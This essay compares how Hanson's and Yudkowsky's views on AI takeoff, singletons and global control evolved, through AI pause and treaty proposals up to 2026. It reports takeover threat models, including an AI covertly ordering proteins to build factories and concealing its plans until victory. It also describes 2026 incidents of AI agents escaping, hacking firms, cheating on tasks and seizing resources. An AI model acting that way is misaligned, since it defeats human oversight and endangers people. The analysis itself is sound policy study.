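The fullest philosophical treatment of these attitudes is Joe Carlsmith's 2024 essay series "Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI". Carlsmith takes the danger from AI seriously, but he writes mostly about the outlook surrounding it. He uses the term "deep atheism" for the basic distrust of nature, and of intelligence itself, that he sees in Yudkowsky. On this view, nature is indifferent to what happens to us, and a brilliant mind may want nothing we would recognise as good. If we can't rely on anything outside us to make things go well, someone who cares has to steer events.

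Carlsmith borrows the Chinese terms yang, for active control, and yin, for receptiveness and letting things be. Yudkowsky's outlook is strongly yang. Carlsmith notes that our civilisation has learned to be wary of people who want that much control, and he thinks we should stay wary. Yudkowsky held that if an extremely powerful AI optimises for even slightly wrong values, it will make the world worthless. Carlsmith points out that people's values also differ slightly, so by the same reasoning each of us should fear a future shaped by anyone else's considered wishes, and should want control for himself. The 2004 proposal avoids this only if people's considered wishes agree closely enough.

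An essay by Carlsmith takes up a charge Hanson made after 2008, that people who fear AI treat it as an alien "other", much as people have treated foreigners. Carlsmith takes the charge seriously, but he replies that people who worry about AI mainly fear that it will kill them and take what they have, and that liberal tolerance has never required anyone to put up with that. He also resists the idea that humans and machines are just two sides with different goals, each trying to grab the universe. Humans value respecting other people's boundaries and being willing to share, so we would lose something by treating every mind with other goals as an enemy.

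Trusting something is partly predicting that it won't hurt you and partly being willing to depend on it when you can't be sure, which helps explain why temperament and forecast are so hard to separate in the 2008 record. Yudkowsky was unwilling to depend on a process that no one was steering. Hanson was willing to, even if the process changed people's values, but he was far less willing to depend on a small team that promised to steer well. With better forecasts, both men would know how likely each kind of trust is to end in disaster, but they would still have to decide how much unavoidable risk to take with each.

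## Whether their preferences changed as the forecasts did

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky could only say what they would want if their forecasts proved wrong. Parts of both forecasts have since proved wrong. A preference that rests on a forecast should change when events contradict the forecast, but need not change when they confirm it.

### The debate at Jane Street

The two men restated their positions in June 2011 in a debate at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. The debate book includes the transcript, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2011), *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011*. The audience voted on whether the first party to achieve an explosion in machine intelligence would soon control a larger part of the world than the first farmers and industrialists had. Yudkowsky argued that it would. In his scenario, "a brain in a box in a basement", a small team adds a few insights of its own to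 published research and builds an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. He guessed that people were about ten large insights away from understanding intelligence.

Hanson compared a mind to New York. A planner could design a city in the desert with better roads and pipes, but few people would move there, because New York is good mainly for the thousands of things people do in it. He argued that a mind, too, is powerful mostly because of how much it contains, and that a machine in a basement would start with almost nothing. Yudkowsky thought intelligence was more like a car, a single machine that runs because of its overall design. He pointed out that chimpanzees have nearly the same brain areas as people, yet four chimpanzees can't compete with one person. Hanson replied that people pulled ahead because language let them accumulate culture.

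They also disagreed about how much a small lead matters. Yudkowsky cited an analysis by Shulman in which whoever can run ems 10 per cent faster soon controls the whole market. Hanson answered that it is hard to be better at many things at once, and that even being twice as good at one thing is not often a big advantage. Yudkowsky conceded the point for real markets, because they are inefficient. He recalled a study in which some factories were five times as productive as others, yet the worst took ten years to close.

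Before the debate, 45 people voted for Yudkowsky's side and 40 for Hanson's. Afterwards, 32 voted for Yudkowsky's and 33 for Hanson's. Hanson gained on Yudkowsky, but the clearest change was that 20 fewer people took a side. Hanson wrote a few days later that people could probably infer little about him from the result, since contrarians usually win such debates.

Yudkowsky expected a local takeoff and also wanted to make one more likely. He said he would prefer more secrecy in AI research because it helps "localized concentrations of intelligence", and this made him feel slightly better about the outcome. His own institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped that everyone else would publish. When someone asked about secret government projects, he said he was not very afraid of them, because governments had been very bad at basic AI research and he thought the problem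 needed good methods and well-chosen people, not more staff or more computers.

### What became of the forecasts

Neither man had forecast deep learning, the method that has since produced the strongest AI systems. Developers build a large network of simple units and adjust it over an enormous number of examples until it performs well, rather than writing a mind's rules by hand or copying a brain.

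In September 2021 Yudkowsky discussed AI risk with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who funds research on AI safety. He wrote that deep learning had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" than the picture he had presented to Hanson. He took this as a sign that reality can be more extreme than the claims he felt sure of, not as a point for Hanson. He now allowed that an AI's abilities might rise sharply just because a company enlarged its training run, before the AI did anything to improve itself. But he still expected an AI well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann, able to read its own code and experiment on copies of itself, to go foom.

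In 2023 a reader went through the debate book looking for predictions that events had since tested. For each one, the reader asked which forecast would have left someone who believed it more surprised by what happened.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people build AI by typing in facts, as the Cyc project tried to? | Almost certainly not | A promising approach | Language models overtook Cyc |
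| Will AI or ems come first? | AI | Ems, by a small margin | AI; nobody has emulated a human brain |
| Can AI systems share what they have learned? | With great difficulty | More easily as designs converge | Developers adapt one trained network to many tasks, but usually train new models afresh |
| Will one project's better methods spread to others? | Mostly not | Yes | Most developers now use the same basic design, the transformer, so improvements spread quickly |
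| Does progress depend more on ideas or on computing power? | Ideas; a desktop computer from 2008, or even 1996, might run a human-level mind | Accumulated knowledge and computing power | Developers made most of their gains with vastly more computing power |

The reviewer thought Hanson had done a little better overall, but other readers challenged several of the verdicts. One would have given Yudkowsky the point on sharing, because companies throw away so much and start again. Another doubted the verdict on computing power, arguing that researchers in 2008 would have got further with today's papers and their own old machines than with today's chips and no papers. Yudkowsky has also claimed credit for predicting that simple designs would handle many subjects. The reviewer searched the book for an argument Yudkowsky remembered making, that the brain has no special region for designing cars,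 and did not find it.

Both men can claim some support from the evidence on how much content a mind needs. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero learned in a few days to play Go better than any person, without studying human games. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that centuries of human skill are worth little to a well-designed learner. Hanson thought it was very weak evidence, since he had always expected narrow tools to improve quickly. Language models then learned from a large share of everything people have written, which fits Hanson's view that a mind needs a great deal of content. But one general design absorbed that content within months, and Yudkowsky had said in 2011 that an AI could cheat by downloading what it needed from the internet.

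One step in Yudkowsky's 2011 takeover story has come true without the rest. He imagined an AI that solves protein folding, emails DNA sequences to a commercial laboratory, and receives the proteins 72 hours later as the first parts of its own factories. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold program predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements. It could do nothing else, and DeepMind later released the code. The ability therefore arrived in a narrow tool that many laboratories could use, as Hanson would have expected.

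Only some of these results bear on who will hold power. Those about Cyc and ems concern which kind of machine comes first. How easily methods spread and how much computing power a project needs both affect whether a small team can get far ahead of everyone else, and on both the evidence favours Hanson. A small team can't build a leading AI unnoticed if doing so takes huge buildings full of chips.

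### How far ahead is the leader?

The strongest current support for Hanson is that the leading AI companies keep overtaking one another. *Data-centre slowdown*, an opinion column in Mint, notes this and adds that Chinese models stay only a few months behind American ones. It predicts that the first company with a fully self-improving model will gain a lead of a month or two at most, partly because rivals can hire each other's workers. Hanson gave the same reason in 2011, when he said that a firm that moves to Silicon Valley has accepted that its secrets will leave with its employees.

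The column gives no measurements, and companies may hold back their best models, so the gaps between public ones could be misleading. A short lead could also matter much more later if progress speeds up. A leader that stays eight weeks ahead is 1.4 times as capable as its nearest rival if abilities double every sixteen weeks, and 256 times as capable if they double every week. Hanson agreed in 2011 that, other things being equal, faster progress in AI makes a local takeoff more likely.

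In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories see a real risk that AI's abilities will then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. This supports Yudkowsky's forecast that AI will help make better AI, but not his expectation of a single winner, because several companies think they are close. It is also a prediction by people who know the work well but may overrate its importance.

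Events in 2026 also provided the first evidence of how copies of one mind treat each other, which Hanson and Yudkowsky could only guess at in 2008. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes AI agents that began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July. Swarms of agents worked together to cheat on their tasks and to gain resources and internet access. They also argued, pressured one another and chose leaders. Hanson had doubted that copies would hold a cartel together, and these cooperated more than he might have expected, though not as one mind. But they were language models on assigned tasks, not copies of a person with a life and property to protect.

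The incidents fit less well with what Yudkowsky wrote in 2021, when he thought a sensible AI would conceal its plans until it was almost certain to win. A young AI escaping and running around the internet seemed to him like the plot of a science-fiction film, though he didn't rule it out and suspected he might be underrating early, chaotic trouble. Hanson's liability scheme depends on small, visible accidents of this kind. But a more capable AI may still hide its plans, and people who have seen clumsy escapes could wrongly conclude that they will always get a warning.

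### From a friendly singleton to a ban

Yudkowsky's plan changed much more than his view of the danger. In 2008 he hoped that a careful team would build a friendly AI before anyone built an unfriendly one. By 2021 he was describing a default outcome in which an AI's operators explain away each warning sign and then everyone dies.

In a long list of reasons to expect disaster, published in June 2022, Yudkowsky argued that the first team with a controllable AI would have to use it for a "pivotal act", a single decisive step that prevents everyone else from building a deadly one. His usual example was an AI that destroys all the world's graphics processors, the chips used to train AI. He meant this to illustrate how much power the step would take, not as the actual plan. A team that carried out such an act would need a singleton's power to overrule everyone, if only briefly.

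That year the AI researcher Andrew Critch objected that a laboratory planning to impose its will on the world gives everyone else good reason to fear it and makes cooperation on safety harder. Critch takes the danger from AI very seriously, but his objection is almost the same as Hanson's complaint in 2008 that Yudkowsky's plan sounded like a declaration of war.

In March 2023 Yudkowsky publicly gave up on the careful team and called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wanted countries to shut down the large computing clusters, cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI, and track every advanced chip sold. He wrote that they should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike, even at some risk of war. In their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate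 Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the case at length and proposed that nobody should own more than a handful of advanced chips without international monitoring.

Yudkowsky had also changed his forecast of what AI requires, and under the new forecast a ban could work. If a desktop computer from 1996 could run a human-level mind, as he had suggested in 2008, no government could stop every team that wanted to try. A ban can work only if dangerous AI needs large numbers of chips that few companies can make. In 2011 he had dismissed the idea that governments could get far by buying more computers, but companies have since made progress largely that way, so governments can now limit AI development by controlling chips.

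The importance of ideas still limits how long a ban could work. Suppose better methods cut the number of chips needed for a dangerous system by two-thirds every year. A system that needs 100,000 chips at first would need only about 400 after five years. This helps explain why Yudkowsky and Soares also want to stop people from publishing research that makes AI training more efficient.

His estimate of whether anyone could make a powerful AI friendly also changed. Suppose a future with a friendly AI is worth 100, a future without superintelligence is worth 40, and extinction is worth nothing. If a careful team has a 50 per cent chance of finishing first, and a 90 per cent chance of success if it does, the race is worth 45, slightly more than a ban that is certain to hold. If the team's chance of success drops to 5 per cent, the race is worth 2.5, less than a ban with a 10 per cent chance of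 holding, which is worth 4. Someone with the same values throughout could therefore support the race in 2008 and the ban in 2023.

The ban also resembles the line of retreat Yudkowsky once suggested to Hanson, since he and Soares hope people will use the time to improve human intelligence, so that smarter people can solve the problem.

### Would the treaty be a singleton?

A treaty that states enforce would not meet Bostrom's definition of a singleton, because the states keep their armies, collect their own taxes and can withdraw. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, tested a bomb in 2006, and has kept its weapons since. The proposed ban is closer to Russell's neighbours with lasers, and would create one of Yudkowsky's stable global properties without a singleton.

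But the ban would have to be stricter than the treaty on nuclear weapons. The world has survived North Korea's bombs, but Yudkowsky forecasts that a single successful violation of the ban would kill everyone. If each of 190 states independently had a 1 per cent chance of breaking the ban within ten years, the chance that none did would be about 15 per cent. If only ten states could obtain enough chips, it would rise to about 90 per cent. Inspectors would therefore have to control the supply of chips, and might need to inspect factories, data centres and laboratories in every country for decades. If they could also order an attack on a nuclear power that refused, states would have little sovereignty left over computing.

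It is hard to call even this arrangement a singleton, because nobody could stop the United States or China, its strongest signatories, from ending it by leaving. Preventing that would require an authority above them with its own military, which would be a singleton. Yudkowsky does not propose such an authority. His ban would instead keep power divided among states, an odd result for someone who once defended singletons. As long as it holds, nobody can build the machine that he expected to rule the world.

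### Hanson on descendants and committees

Hanson wrote two more posts about the dispute after the Jane Street debate. In 2011 he argued that future superintelligences will owe their abilities mostly to their knowledge and computing resources, and that most successes in AI come when hardware gets cheap enough for researchers to use old methods more vigorously. The growth of deep learning fits this very well, although he also cited Cyc and expected the knowledge to come from many small projects.

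In his 2013 post, Hanson answered Yudkowsky's charge from the year before that he judged AI by a single analogy, to farming and industry, and saw no point in fighting the resulting world of poor, competing AIs because he found it so consistent with "The Way Things Should Be." In the reply, which he and Yudkowsky later reprinted, Hanson denied claiming that one analogy was true and the others false. He said that the three great jumps in growth gave him a useful but weak starting estimate, and that the gains had spread more equally in each successive jump. He defended his method of forecasting but did not respond to the accusation that he approved of the result.

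When language models drew wide attention in 2023, Hanson listed what a disaster by foom would require. An AI would have to find a way of improving itself far better than any its rivals had, its owners would have to miss what was happening, and it would have to acquire plans of its own and goals very different from those it had shown before. He thought the combination very unlikely. If four such steps were independent and each had a 30 per cent chance, the chance of all four would be 0.8 per cent. But an AI that improves extremely fast is harder for its owners to watch, so someone who grants the first step should raise the chance of the others.

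He also argued that much of the fear of AI is a fear of the future in general, because our descendants will differ from us whether they are machines or not. He developed this in *This Time Is Always Different*, a 2026 Overcoming Bias post about the campaign for a pause. He wrote that AIs are our descendants, not rivals who happen to live beside us. In his view, they inherit our values, including some respect for ancestors, because developers make them by distilling the behaviour and ideals in human texts. He concluded that we should treat them with the indulgence we usually give descendants, expecting them to disagree with us and to win conflicts with us. He thought there was a risk that they would kill us, but called that outcome "hardly something to expect".

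This argument replaces one that the arrival of language models had weakened. In 2008 Hanson expected ems, which would be less likely to strip people of legal protection because they would have human memories and relatives. Language models have no such memories, but he can still regard them as family by treating human writing as what they inherit from us. The comparison is weaker than it was for ems, because a model learns from texts by murderers and swindlers as well as good people, and its developers then train it further for their own purposes. One reader of the post accepted that AIs are our descendants but pointed out that we don't let children drive until they are old enough.

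Hanson opposes a pause partly because people have often blocked large changes, at least in one region, and he thinks those regions have usually done badly. He knows of no committee that could block a change, waited until it looked good, and then allowed it; in his experience such bodies block change indefinitely. He also argues that people learn about AI mainly by using it, so they would learn little during a pause. He calls the powers a committee would need to enforce a global pause "scary huge".

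The historical claim is too strong. Drug regulators keep each new drug off the market until its maker shows that it works, yet they approve dozens a year. In 1974 biologists agreed to stop some experiments that combined the genes of different species, and resumed them under safety rules within about two years. Developers could also learn a lot during a pause by studying the models they already have. But drug rules apply within countries, while the 1974 pause was an agreement among scientists, and neither required threatening a nuclear power. So the examples don't refute Hanson's objection to the power of a global committee, and that objection doesn't depend on how dangerous he thinks AI is.

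He would still accept modest liability for the worse scenarios and insurance against job loss. He recommended the same or similar measures in 2008.

### Too little competition between cultures

Hanson has become much more pessimistic about unplanned change. From about 2023 he argued that the world suffers from cultural drift. For most of history, people lived in many small cultures, and those with harmful customs tended to die out or copy their neighbours. Today a few very large cultures are merging into nearly a single world culture. War, famine and disease eliminate fewer of them, while their values change faster than before. Harmful customs can therefore spread everywhere, with no rival culture to show the harm by comparison. His main example is low fertility, which he expects to shrink the world's population and slow innovation until small groups with many children, such as the Amish,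 become dominant.

In 2008 Hanson described how competition changes people's values and did not seem alarmed. In the 2026 post he wrote that the world is "going bad" because of too many big cultural changes. He worries that customs decay without competition to select among them, whereas Yudkowsky worried that competition would eliminate customs that people value. Yudkowsky had always doubted that a process without anyone in charge would turn out well. Bostrom had warned that a singleton would face a danger similar to the one Hanson describes.

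Hanson's new worry about cultural drift is an important test because it has little to do with AI. He reached the view that the world needs many competing parts while thinking about birth rates, and that view does not rest on any forecast about foom. He also sees little prospect of usefully slowing change overall, so the worry has not made him want an authority to do it.

### Fearing both AI and its controllers

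Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, shares much of Yudkowsky's fear and much of Hanson's distrust. In a 2023 essay he put the chance that AI destroys humanity at about 10 per cent. He also thought that many plans to save the world would give a small group extreme power and rely on it to be wise. He proposed speeding up technologies that protect people without giving anyone control over others, such as vaccines, air filters, secure software and better ways of checking information. He calls this d/acc, short for defensive, decentralised or differential acceleration.

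If defence becomes easy, independent communities can be safe without anyone ruling them all. Assadi lists this as one of three ways to avoid an unchosen future. But d/acc may be too slow. A superintelligence that arrives within a few years could find an attack that nobody has prepared for, and if Yudkowsky's forecast is right, it would.

In 2025 Buterin considered what he would support if defence and liability were not enough. He suggested building a switch into industrial AI chips that could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. To keep running, the chips would need new signatures every week from three international bodies. The same signatures would cover every chip, so the bodies could only stop all of them or none.

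This design addresses much of the fear of a committee, since its members gain nothing over their rivals by using their power. But any of the three bodies could still stop the world's computers by withholding its signature, and a state that secretly made its own chips would have an enormous advantage during the pause. Buterin accepts a global rule only when he sees no alternative, and then tries to design it so that nobody can use it to rule over others. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether anyone should have such power, and gave less attention to how tightly it could be limited.

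### What companies and governments offered in 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* asks for less than Buterin's switch or Yudkowsky's ban. Its signatories want the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI, so that the world can slow it if it chooses. They explain that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Alexander and Assadi described the same trap, which the signatories are also in.

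In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development until safeguards catch up. According to Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, he thought the best way was to regulate every American frontier company and place permanent outside evaluators inside them. The heads of OpenAI and xAI publicly agreed with him. On 29 September Donald Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, pointed out that the accord does not mention pacing the frontier.

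The accord creates no common authority. Its signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated binding agreements with companies over foreign investment writes that a government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody can show that a company has broken a commitment worded that way. The only firm promise is that the companies will meet regularly to set standards.

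| Proposal | What it would stop | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Nothing; each company is to set up its own controls and audits | Nobody |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Nothing yet; it would develop tools for slowing AI | Governments, if they later agreed to use the tools |
| Buterin's switch | Most industrial AI computing, for a year or two | Any of three international bodies |
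| Yudkowsky's ban | Work towards superintelligence, indefinitely | States, by force if necessary |

Hanson published his post on the pause before the accord, and his objection to a committee with huge powers does not apply to a document that gives nobody any power. He might welcome the regular meetings, since shared standards were on his 2008 list of things that keep competitors close together. In 2021, Yudkowsky predicted something like this weak response. He pointed out that Covid-19 had killed 600,000 Americans without changing American institutions much, and he expected officials to use an AI catastrophe to expand their budgets without doing anything effective. The accord fits that prediction, but the appeal from more than a thousand AI workers, who asked governments for ways to slow their own industry, fits it less easily. Hiscott and Hendrycks also report on Team Human, a new public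 campaign for an international agreement to slow AI.

### What moved and what stayed

Yudkowsky still believes that one sufficiently capable AI would overrule everyone and that its goals would then decide the future. He also still thinks the world needs at least one rule that nobody can break, but he has changed his mind about who should enforce it. In 2011 he trusted a small secret team and had no use for governments. Now he relies on governments to stop every such team, openly and with inspectors. He changed his mind after coming to think it less likely that anyone could make such an AI friendly, and after the discovery that training one takes enormous computing power. His preference for a singleton changed when these forecasts did, as one would expect if it depended on them.

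Hanson's recommendations have hardly changed. He still wants liability, insurance and many competing parties, and he still thinks a sudden takeover by one project very unlikely. His confidence in unplanned change has shifted, and he now pictures the machines as language models rather than ems. The move away from ems need not have weakened his preference for competition, which rested at least as much on the forecast that no project would get far ahead. Events have so far supported that forecast, so he would have had good reason to keep the preference even if he had no dislike of central power.
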